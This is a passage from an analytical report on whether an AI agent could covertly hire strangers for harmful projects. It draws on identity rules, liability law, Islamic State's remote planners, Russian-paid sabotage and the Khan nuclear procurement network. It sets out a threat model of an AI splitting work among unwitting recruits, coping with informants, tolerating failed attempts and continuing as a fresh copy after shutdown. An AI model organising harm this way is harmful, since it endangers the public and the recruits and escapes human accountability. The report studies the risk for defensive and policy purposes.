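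None of this would have made much difference to a $25 errand, because $25 is a tenth of even the lower threshold. The EU goes further by requiring crypto firms to send both parties' details with transfers of any size. From July 2027, its new money-laundering regulation will also forbid banks and crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts. Both laws place duties on firms, so they cover a payment only if a firm handles it.

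Identity rules do less to stop covert hiring than to help investigators trace it after a worker reports a job. Suppose customers of a platform pay for a million small errands a year, and 100 of these belong to one covert project. A complete record of who paid for each errand doesn't show which 100. But if one worker reports a strange job, investigators can use the record to find the payer's other 99.

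### How well the checks work

Some firms haven't carried out the checks. For years, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance let many users trade after giving only an email address. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Governments have also been slow to regulate crypto firms. In June 2025 FATF reported that only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed largely complied with its standards for doing so.

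Remote identity checks also turn away honest people. They typically compare a live picture of someone's face with the photograph on an identity document. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people. One of the systems that treated demographic groups equally still rejected about one genuine applicant in ten. If a platform used that system, many of the honest requesters it turned away would take their errands to a competitor with a lighter check.

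Even an accurate identity check can miss the person behind the arrangement. Many of the suspected mules whose accounts British firms closed had presumably opened them with genuine documents, so the firms knew who they were but not who was directing them. The employers that Christina Chapman's clients deceived had other people's names on file.

This suggests that the shortage of willing account holders limits anonymous hiring more than the quality of the checks does.

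### Identity papers for AI agents

Some proposals would identify the agent as well as the account holder. The simplest would give each agent a unique ID. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal scholar Joshua Krook, objects that the owner of a banned agent can start a fresh copy with a new ID. It also discusses a scheme by Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein that would tie every agent to a human owner and group all of an owner's agents into an "algorithmic corporation". This corporation could sign contracts and spend money, and a court could fine or bankrupt it. Starting a fresh copy would not help the owner, because the copy would belong to the same corporation.

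That scheme would need new law, but payment companies have moved faster. Google, Visa and Mastercard all announced systems in 2025 for purchases by AI agents. In Google's system, a customer digitally signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, and the seller can check it before accepting the order. Card companies have already processed some real purchases through such systems, but the systems are designed for shopping and their use is voluntary.

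A voluntary system identifies agents whose owners don't mind others knowing about them. It would suit a shop manager like Luna, and a cautious gig platform could refuse any agent without a mandate. But a platform short of paying customers, as RentAHuman was in its first weeks, has a strong reason to accept every agent.

### Duties towards the people an AI hires

An AI that employs people openly, through a company, faces different laws. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. If Andon Market were in the EU, applicants would now have to be told that their interviewer was an AI, which Luna didn't always mention. But the rule doesn't require disclosing who owns the AI or what the work is for.

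The Act has stricter requirements, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to recruit and manage workers. The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, and they now apply to employment systems from December 2027.

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps and websites. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and makes platforms explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. This should help inspectors trace the work.

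Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a business counts as a platform if it organises paid work by individuals, at a customer's request and at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the business can be based anywhere. The directive could therefore cover a site like RentAHuman for jobs done in Barcelona or Porto if the site uses such systems. The duties would apply to the site. An AI agent that posts a single job there is only the customer, and the directive doesn't require anyone to identify it.

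Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), although several others already had some of the protections. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted three countries that had written the directive into law and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays over a directive on whistle-blowers. Until a country passes its law, riders there will usually struggle to enforce the new rights against a private company.

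Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must confirm the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must tell the employee in writing.

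The Act doesn't define "primarily", and the dismissal at Andon Market shows why courts will have to. Luna recommended the dismissal only after repeated prompting, so one could argue either that the company relied primarily on Luna or that Luna mostly told the staff what they already thought. Either way, Andon Labs could probably comply by checking the attendance records and writing a letter.

The Act doesn't cover hiring. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that legislators also removed protections for gig workers from the new bill. So the right to a human review covers a shop assistant on Luna's payroll but not a stranger whom an agent pays for one errand.

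These laws are worth having for the workers' sake, but they mostly burden employers whom inspectors can find. A company with a lease and a payroll has to pay for the required reviews and notices, while an anonymous requester can ignore them at little extra risk.

### When the organiser has no guilty mind

Krook argues, mainly from English law, that when an AI hires people for something criminal, sometimes nobody can be held responsible. His introduction describes three situations: an agent goes beyond a lawful instruction, an unknown user directs an agent, or several agents pass instructions between them until no person can see the whole task. He later adds the cases of a user who wants the crime and a group of users.

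Under the innocent-agent principle, a worker who unknowingly carries out a criminal act is innocent, and the law treats the person who used them as the one who did it. Krook describes an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife.

The principle moves the blame up the chain to whoever planned the act. When the planner is an AI, the blame stops at something that has no legal personality and, in the eyes of the law, no mind. It can move further up only if a person above the AI meant the crime or was culpably careless. Krook goes through the parties as follows, leaving out the AI agent, which is never liable:

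| Situation | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User wants the crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable in practice | Hard to prove | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Hard to prove | Depends on knowledge |
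| Several agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He counts 20 outcomes, and the party is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten and escapes liability in nine. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine escapes belong to the AI agent, and nobody expects a court to convict software. A crime can also be punished if only one party is guilty, and the worker may be guilty in every row. The last column is more worrying, because when investigators can't find the user, they may have only the worker to prosecute, which gives them a strong incentive to find the worker guilty.

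Real workers won't always be as ignorant as the wife in the poisoning case. Krook notes that someone who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. Many money mules seem to be in roughly this position.

### Should users and workers be liable without fault?

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. Strict liability means a court can convict someone without proof of intent or carelessness. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and hold developers strictly liable for dangers to society as a whole. He rejects punishing the AI itself, since its owner could open a new account and carry on.

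Strict liability is easier to justify for users than for workers. A user chooses to give an agent money and can limit what it spends, read its messages or switch it off. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who must pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. The analogy supports making users pay compensation more easily than it supports sending them to prison, and users could insure against having to pay. Krook concedes that a court would in practice still ask whether the user knew the agent was dangerous, which brings back the question of fault that strict liability was meant to avoid.

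Strict liability also doesn't help when the user is unknown. A court can't fine someone it can't identify, and heavier penalties give users with something to hide another reason to stay anonymous. Strict liability therefore depends on the identity rules working first.

The proposal seems a mistake for workers. Suppose one errand in 1,000 is part of a crime but looks normal. A worker who does 200 errands a year then has about an 18% chance of committing an offence (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), however careful they are. Workers could refuse all errands from strangers, but then the gig platform would have no workers and honest requesters couldn't get a shop photographed.

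Strict liability might also protect covert projects by discouraging workers from reporting them. A worker who realises days later what a parcel was for can currently call the police without admitting to a crime, but under strict liability the call would incriminate them. If fear of prosecution halved the exposure rate in the earlier 300-task example, the project's chance of staying hidden would rise from about 5% to about 22%.

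In his detailed discussion of workers, Krook argues for a milder rule. Workers would be guilty as accessories only if they knew the essential facts, and courts might gradually develop a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. For example, if an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, the worker should make enquiries first. This is a better rule, especially if it protects workers who report their suspicions promptly, because it would make a money mule who ignores suspicious signs liable without also punishing the photographer.

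Even with reasonable care, though, a worker can't detect a pattern spread across 300 people. The platform can detect it more easily, because its records show when one account has ordered all 300 jobs.

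## Are people recruited online for attacks caught? Remotely guided plots and the informant problem

Someone who agrees to burn down a warehouse for a stranger knows at once that the job is a crime, unlike someone who agrees to photograph a shop. Islamic State, a jihadist group that once ruled much of Syria and Iraq, found people online who would commit such crimes for its cause. Prosecutors and researchers say Russia now finds people who will commit them for money. In both cases, an organiser abroad contacts a recruit and guides them by message, and the recruit acts in a country where the organiser can't safely go.

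Researchers call the Islamic State organisers virtual planners. In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit counts a plot as virtually planned only if its perpetrators had no physical link to the group, such as training or fighting with it. These cases therefore come close to showing what an organiser can achieve with messages alone.

### Islamic State's remote planners

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, counted 38 plots and attacks that Islamic State inspired in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight of them, or 21%, involved a virtual planner. With six other cases, some about travel to join the group, the total is 14 cases and 19 people. Zammit compared several such counts and found that virtual planning accounted for between a fifth and half of all Islamic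 State plots, depending on the region.

Few of these plots succeeded. The attackers reached their target in only one of the eight American plots, and both died before they could get inside. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning*, examined 57 virtually directed plots from 2014 to 2020 and found that 89% failed. Most of the six or so that succeeded used simple methods. He suggests that the others failed because the authorities could intercept the messages and the planners lacked experienced people on the spot. Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, found that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States were less successful than those by fighters whom Islamic State sent home.

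Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman were more impressed in *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (2017). They argued that a planner could offer a recruit everything a physical network once did, and that constant contact let the planner deal with doubts as they arose. Indian intelligence officials believed that one planner was in touch with more than 800 people. Another planner, Rachid Kassim, was guiding a woman in south-east France. When she no longer wanted to carry out the attack he had in mind, he connected her with two women preparing one in Paris.

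Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman take this as evidence of how fast a planner could adapt. But Kassim couldn't get the woman to carry out his original plan, the members of the new group hadn't known each other before, and their attack failed. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman also concede that recruits who weren't trained in person often lack the expertise to do what the planner tells them, the same problem the laser builders had with written instructions.

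The deadliest attack with a reported online link came in March 2024, when four men killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow. One of them said in an interrogation video that a preacher had contacted him through a messaging app and offered him money. A statement made in custody is weak evidence, and Dass cautions that the role of remote direction is unclear. The attackers also seem to have belonged to a wider network inside Russia, so the case doesn't show that messages alone were enough.

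### The informant problem

Virtual planners couldn't reliably tell recruits from people working for the police. In at least three of the eight American plots that Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens describe, the FBI had an informant or undercover agent in touch with the recruit. One recruit in New York State plotted with three accomplices, all of whom worked for the FBI. In another case, the planner himself put a recruit in touch with a trusted contact who was an FBI informant, and the recruit went to prison for 11 years.

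Recruits had the same difficulty. Zammit removed one Australian plot from his count after it emerged at sentencing that both of the recruit's overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

Other plots came to light through tips. One American recruit's father called the emergency services because his son's behaviour worried him. *Operation Silves*, an account of a 2017 plot in Sydney, reports that the plot ran for more than six months before a foreign intelligence service alerted the Australian authorities, who arrested four suspects three days later.

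A recruiter who can't meet people has to accept some risk with every approach. Suppose 5% of the people a recruiter approaches are informants or undercover officers, and the recruiter can't tell them from anyone else. The chance that 20 approaches reach at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Five approaches would carry a risk of about 23%, and 50 approaches about 92%.

This understates the difficulty, because the recruiter works only with people who say yes, and an undercover officer nearly always says yes. Suppose an invitation reaches 1,000 people, of whom 20 are officers or informants, and all 20 accept. Their share of the volunteers then depends on how many of the other 980 are willing:

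| Share of ordinary people who accept | Ordinary volunteers | Officers and informants | Officers and informants as a share of all volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 5% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 30% | 294 | 20 | 6% |

This is a form of adverse selection. The fewer people want to do something, the more likely it is that an apparent volunteer is an officer. The risk is probably among the highest for a recruiter looking for people to die for a cause, and lower for one who pays for vandalism. Someone who posts harmless errands hardly faces the problem, since the police have no reason to apply for them. Requesters who deceive their workers, as the employers of reshipping mules did, also avoid most of it.

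An AI could question candidates more patiently than a human recruiter and compare their answers with thousands of earlier conversations. But an undercover officer can prepare good answers, and can also meet the recruit in person, which the AI can't do.

An informant doesn't necessarily expose the organiser, who may be only a name on a screen, but does expose anyone the organiser introduces to them. The informant problem is therefore most serious for work that needs several recruits to cooperate. If five recruits have to work together and each has a 5% chance of being an informant, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is, and that person may identify the others.

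### Strangers paid for sabotage

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European authorities have linked fires, vandalism and other attacks to Russian intelligence. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, call this a "gig-economy of sabotage", according to Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*.

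The most detailed count comes from two research institutes, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people involved. About 95% of these people were not formally affiliated with Russian intelligence. Forty-four had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. All but one of the 172 acted at least partly for money, even those who sympathised with Russia.

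The pay was often low. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left immediately afterwards, and most of that group received only a few hundred euros. Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, cites analysts who found offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious crimes. Some saboteurs received nothing. ICCT found that recruiters often began with a small payment for a simple task and then offered more money for more serious work, much as criminals recruit money mules and laptop hosts.

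These cases are less purely remote than Islamic State's virtually planned plots. Friends often recruited friends, and some Ukrainian refugees heard from prewar acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence. Eleven Serbians arrested in September 2025 had reportedly trained in Serbia with a twelfth man, who is still at large. Roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. An organiser in Russia may therefore need to persuade only one stranger, who then recruits the rest of the group from people they know and trust.

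### Dylan Earl's chain of recruits

Dylan Earl's case in London shows how such a chain can form. On 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that handled satellite equipment and aid for Ukraine. The judge's remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) trace the order to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary group that the British government had banned as a terrorist organisation.

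Earl, a 20-year-old living in Leicester, had contacted the group online in June 2023. He offered the job to an online contact in Croydon, Jake Reeves. Reeves passed it to Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver through his mother. So there were four people between the Russian organisers and the driver, but some of them already knew each other.

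Nobody below Earl knew the purpose of the fire beforehand. Prosecutors accepted that Reeves and the three men he and Mensah recruited learned only afterwards why somebody wanted it. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. Compartmentation therefore worked in the sense that people committed a serious crime without knowing whom it served, partly because they didn't ask. Mensah told a probation officer that he was off work with an injured leg and that Reeves had offered him £20,000.

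The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, but the organisers thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. LBC reports that the court heard the men were "amateurs" who never received the promised money. Mensah and Reeves spent weeks asking for it. The failure to pay seems to have hurt the organisers' recruiting less than one would expect. When Earl began planning further attacks, Reeves agreed to help and approached Mensah again, and Mensah was willing to consider it.

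Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and stopped the later plans. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August, more than four months after the fire.

Other people had known about the plans and did not stop them. Ashton Evans, who knew Earl through drug dealing, learned about the warehouse attack in advance and encouraged him. Reeves boasted to a close friend about working for Wagner. People with crimes of their own to hide may be less likely to call the police, which makes them safer recruits in that respect, but they are also more likely to attract police attention for other reasons.

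Earl received a 17-year sentence, according to Reuters (2025). Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* gives a combined total of 29 years for Earl and Reeves, which leaves 12 for Reeves. Mensah received ten years, Rose nine years and ten months, and Asmena eight years.

The defence argued that men who didn't know about the terrorist purpose shouldn't receive longer sentences because of it. The judge disagreed and compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without knowing that it holds medicine for a gravely ill person. The burglar's crime is still more serious because of what was inside. The men's ignorance reduced the extra punishment but did not remove it. Someone who takes a criminal job from a stranger can therefore receive a longer sentence if the stranger's purpose turns out to be worse than it seemed.

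ICCT classes Earl's group among the ideological "believers", but the judge thought Earl's main motive was greed and that his approval of Russia's war might have been role play. The difference matters for estimating how many people a distant organiser could recruit, because far more people want money than support Wagner.

### Believers and paid recruits

The two campaigns look very different in the available counts:

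| | Islamic State's virtual planners | Sabotage attributed to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' main motive | Belief | Money |
| Number counted | 57 plots, 2014–2020 | 151 incidents, February 2022 to February 2026 |
| Share that failed | 89% | 19% foiled, in an earlier count of 110 |
| What happened to organisers | Several killed or arrested | Few identified or caught |

The earlier count appears in *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, which lists 89 acts that the perpetrators carried out and 21 that the authorities foiled.

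Vandalism and arson are easier than the attacks Islamic State usually wanted, and an organiser who hopes to cause alarm may count a badly executed fire as a success, so these failure rates don't show that paid strangers are more competent than believers. ICCT found that, within the Russian campaign, believers were willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks and earned more for them. Two men who travelled from Spain to attack a Lithuanian manufacturer failed to set its equipment on fire.

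Paying strangers does make recruits easier to find. A recruiter who relies on belief has to find somebody who already sympathises or spend weeks winning somebody over, whereas Earl only had to offer Reeves a job. Islamic State seldom used money this way in the United States. One planner arranged to get $700 to the recruit he later introduced to an FBI informant. HSToday reports that a Baltimore man, Mohamed Elshinawy, is the only person in the United States known to have received thousands of dollars from the group for an attack.

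Arrests can come quickly, as Earl's did, but they don't always. Three Ukrainians who damaged a railway in eastern Poland in November 2025 returned immediately to Belarus. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. Some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the total shows how many people can commit small acts of sabotage without being identified.

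### Plots that nobody counted

All these figures depend on what the authorities discover and publish. A foiled plot that reaches court leaves messages, witness statements and a judgment, but a recruit who loses interest and deletes the conversation usually leaves no public record. An attack whose organiser stays hidden may be counted as the work of one person acting alone. Investigators first believed this of at least two French attacks linked to Rachid Kassim.

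Missing cases could change the failure rate. Of the 57 plots Dass studied, about 51 failed. If virtual planners also guided ten successful attacks that investigators attributed to people acting alone, the rate would fall from 89% to 76%. If instead another 50 plots collapsed before anyone noticed, it would rise to about 95%.

Even the known cases are hard to count. Zammit points out that Cragin and Weil found 17 virtually planned plots in Western countries between 2014 and 2017, while separate counts for Europe, the United States and Australia add up to 29 over the same period or a shorter one. The counts use different definitions, and it can be hard to tell whether a message contained an instruction or only encouragement.

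Sabotage is also hard to count and to attribute. ICCT added 41 incidents in its 2026 update, and 29 of them had happened before the second half of 2025 but came to light later, often because an investigation had ended. Recent totals will probably rise too. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* notes that intelligence agencies keep some foiled plots secret, so these may also be missing. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) describes a public database that labels events as "suspected Russian activity" but warns that the label does not attribute them to Russia. A long list of suspicious fires is therefore weaker evidence of remote direction than one case with recovered messages.

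Petter Nesser, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, writes in the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* that his master's thesis on terrorism in Europe covered no completed attacks. The month he submitted it, jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, their deadliest attack in Europe up to that time. He has studied foiled plots and completed attacks together ever since.

### An organiser beyond arrest

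The judge in the Earl case said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". The recruits faced years in prison. The people who commissioned the fire lost a helper and part of a fee, which they may never have intended to pay.

Military strikes killed several of Islamic State's best-known virtual planners in 2015 and 2016, and another planner, in Somalia, gave himself up to the authorities, although Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argued that virtual planning spared a group's key operatives the risk of capture or death. The number of virtually planned plots fell sharply after 2016. Dass attributes this partly to the planners' deaths and partly to Islamic State's loss of territory. The two causes are hard to separate.

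Nobody can imprison an AI, and it would be easier to replace than a planner such as Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker who took time to build his status among English-speaking supporters. If someone shut down one copy, another with the same message history could continue the conversation, as long as it didn't depend on the same servers or accounts.

An organiser that doesn't care what happens to its recruits can also tolerate a high failure rate. If attempts are independent and each has an 11% chance of success, as in Dass's sample, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰). A project that needs three successes in a row has about a one in 750 chance (0.11³). Frequent arrests therefore protect much better against a long covert project than against a single harmful act.

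The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because each arrest gives investigators messages, payment records and names. News of long sentences might also discourage recruits, although the people who wanted quick money in these cases don't seem to have thought much about prison.

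## Can a hidden buyer assemble something complex? Covert procurement for weapons programmes

Building a machine from parts made by strangers in different countries is much harder than setting fire to a warehouse, which takes one night and doesn't require anything to fit together. The nearest precedent for building one in secret is covert procurement, in which a government or its agents buy equipment for a weapons programme from companies that often don't know what it is for.

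The best-known case is the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium. Enrichment, usually done with gas centrifuges, raises the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a nuclear reaction. Khan first bought centrifuge technology for Pakistan, then sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network had thousands of parts made by people who didn't know what they were making. Libya placed a huge order but never got a working enrichment plant from it.

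### Parts from thirteen countries

*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) summarises the findings of *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a study of Khan's network that Mark Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did deals with Khan. They were loosely connected, and some also did legitimate business or started deals of their own. The network began under state control and became a largely private criminal enterprise.

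Libya hired Khan to have centrifuge parts made, assemble them elsewhere, and then install and run the machines outside Tripoli. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, found that the parts and equipment came from suppliers in 13 countries, including Switzerland and South Korea (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, 2008). According to Dawn, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei said that a component could be designed, made, shipped, assembled and used, each in a different country. Investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops.

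According to the IAEA, the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, and intermediaries coordinated the work and subcontracted it to manufacturers abroad. An AI would be doing something similar if it split a project among firms that each saw only one part.

### The factory in Shah Alam

One of those workshops was a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, owned by Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE. It had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and the oil industry. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) traced the centrifuge order to Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was close to Khan. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time, and covered 14 types of component. SCOPE sent the components to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

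The staff believed the parts were for oil and gas. Workers said so to reporters whom the company let into the factory in February 2004, according to the Taipei Times (2004), and the police concluded that the managers hadn't known the parts' real purpose either. The company and Malaysia both stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the police relied partly on what Tahir told them. But the police also showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear officials, who found it hard to say that the parts came from a centrifuge, so a machinist had little chance of recognising them. The parts SCOPE made could not have formed a complete centrifuge.

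The SCOPE case is stronger evidence for compartmentation than the London arson, because SCOPE's workers had an ordinary job making ordinary-looking parts. The men who burned the London warehouse didn't know whom they were working for, but they knew they were committing a crime.

However, the police thought that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, probably knew that their goods could be for enrichment. The factory also had an expert on site who knew what the parts were for, although the machining was routine. He was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended as a full-time technical consultant. Tinner set up the machines and looked after the drawings, and the staff found him careful and suspected nothing.

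### What Libya got for its money

Libya's nuclear weapons effort ran from the mid-1980s to 2003, and its attempts to build centrifuges began a little earlier. The IAEA's account includes these purchases:

| When | What Libya bought | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s to 1992 | Help from a foreign centrifuge expert | No working centrifuge |
| 1986 | A uranium-processing plant in modules | Partly assembled, never operated |
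| 1989–1991 | Centrifuge information from Khan | Libya thought it poor value for money |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | One machine tested successfully by October 2000, but no complete group of machines by April 2002 |
| 2000–2003 | 10,000 centrifuges of a newer type | Many parts, but none of the rotating ones |
| 2001 or 2002 | Documents on nuclear weapon design | No work on them, according to Libya |

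The purchases saved Libya time. Its technicians spent about a decade working with a foreign expert without producing a working centrifuge. After the network delivered assembled machines, they had one running within about three years. In a 2004 report, the IAEA called the network's existence "of decisive importance" to Libya's secret programme.

But a plant needs thousands of centrifuges working together, not just one that runs. Libya never even put uranium into its centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). A buyer can also own equipment for years without using it. Libya received the modules for the modular plant in 1986 and kept them in storage until 1998, according to the *Libya Nuclear Overview* by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security.

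The sellers were also unreliable. Libya ordered 20 tonnes of a uranium compound and received about two. Tahir told the police that one middleman had failed to obtain pipes that Libya had already paid for. A buyer can hardly sue over a secret order, so it has to rely on the seller wanting repeat business. The Libyan order was so large that cheating on it might have earned a seller more than repeat business would.

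### Why the parts never became a plant

One explanation is that Libya ran out of time. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Investigators removed five containers of centrifuge parts in boxes with SCOPE's logo. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, only a year after parts for the newer centrifuges had begun arriving in quantity. In 2007 Fitzpatrick thought that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by then if it had continued.

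A large piece of the plant had also yet to arrive. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that, after the seizure, a raid near Johannesburg uncovered a system built to operate 1,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a physicist who has studied the network for years, told the same newspaper in 2008 that Khan's people had been ready to supply expertise on the ground when Libya gave up. Libya stopped before the builders reached the hardest part, so the plant should not be treated as finished work that failed.

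Time doesn't explain the earlier failures, though. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who reconstructed the Libyan and Iraqi programmes from archives and interviews, attributes them to weak institutions. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from CISAC, the Stanford research centre where she worked on the subject, says Muammar Gaddafi dismantled much of the Libyan state to keep power for himself. That left nobody able to supervise a complicated project properly. She also argues that neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made the bomb his top priority, according to the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna.

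Libya seems to have recognised part of this problem in January 1984, when a senior official turned down Khan's first offer to sell it centrifuge technology because the work would require more industry and science than the country had. About twenty years later Libya had far more equipment, but the IAEA concluded that the country still could not design or make weapon components.

Pakistan is the most useful comparison, because Khan did much of the buying for both countries. His purchases for Pakistan had the state's authority, funding and support, and they went to a laboratory he ran himself, where engineers could learn from each failure. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Covert procurement can therefore contribute to something extremely complex if the buyer already has an organisation that knows what to do with the parts. The quality of the procurement is unlikely to explain why the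 two countries had different results. But a comparison of two countries can't show how much each factor mattered, and Pakistan also started earlier and wanted the bomb more urgently.

### The people who knew

SCOPE's machinists could not have exposed the Libyan project because they knew nothing about it, but Urs Tinner could have. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted him, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich of helping Libya's weapons programme. Jordans and Keaten (2012) report in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that prosecutors had evidence the family had cooperated with American officials since at least June 2003. The prosecutors also said the three had tampered with centrifuge parts to stop them working properly. Urs Tinner claimed on Swiss television that he had told the CIA about the shipment on the BBC China.

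The consultant who understood what the factory was making was also helping the CIA for at least the last few months there. Compartmentation had kept the secret from 30 people who might have gossiped, but it made the project depend on a few who knew enough to betray it. Replacing one of them would have meant finding another engineer with the same rare skills and telling him the secret too.

The network also had trouble telling real suppliers from false ones. James Lawler, a retired CIA officer who now writes spy novels, took on the job of disrupting nuclear procurement in the mid-1990s. In The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, he describes setting up companies abroad that looked like ordinary vendors and sold buyers deliberately faulty equipment. He says that no more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full-time. He is describing his own operation,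 and outsiders can't check much of his story. But it describes the informant problem with the seller as the informant. A covert buyer looking for someone willing to sell restricted goods is likely to find a seller who works for the government.

Faulty parts can do more damage than missing ones. A buyer knows to reorder a crate that doesn't arrive, but may spend months looking for a mistake in its own work if a part has a hidden defect. Only someone who understood the parts could tell a defect from a mistake, and Libya was short of such people.

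Lawler's account also suggests that the network was less secret than its long life implies. Khan offered Libya centrifuges in 1984 and was still supplying it in 2003, but at least one government was watching during the later part of that period. An intelligence service may let a project run to learn who else is involved, so a buyer can't conclude from years without an arrest that nobody has noticed.

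Business Recorder reports that American and British intelligence still failed to detect another shipment, which turned up in Libya the March after the seizure. Tahir claimed that a further consignment for Libya, on the BBC China itself, also went through without any action. It is also uncertain whether the seizure was what ended the programme. Secret talks with Libya were already under way, and American officials in Dawn's *Seizure of N-parts led to Libya's decision* differ over how much the seizure influenced Gaddafi.

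Around 40 people had been publicly linked to Khan by 2007, but Fitzpatrick counted only a few of them in prison. Khan spent years under house arrest in Pakistan. In a review of Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, Leonard Weiss notes Albright's frustration that nearly all of Khan's associates had escaped serious penalties. Urs Tinner, who had helped to stop the network, spent 1,536 days in custody, longer than his eventual sentence.

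### A missile and a supercomputer

Missile programmes have run into similar trouble. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on a ballistic missile called the Condor II. A group of European companies supplied much of the technology. In 1988 American customs agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California over an attempt to send restricted missile materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew, and Argentina gave the project up in the early 1990s under American pressure, before anyone had produced a usable missile. The three governments and their suppliers could not keep such a large project hidden long enough to finish it, though money and politics also played a part.

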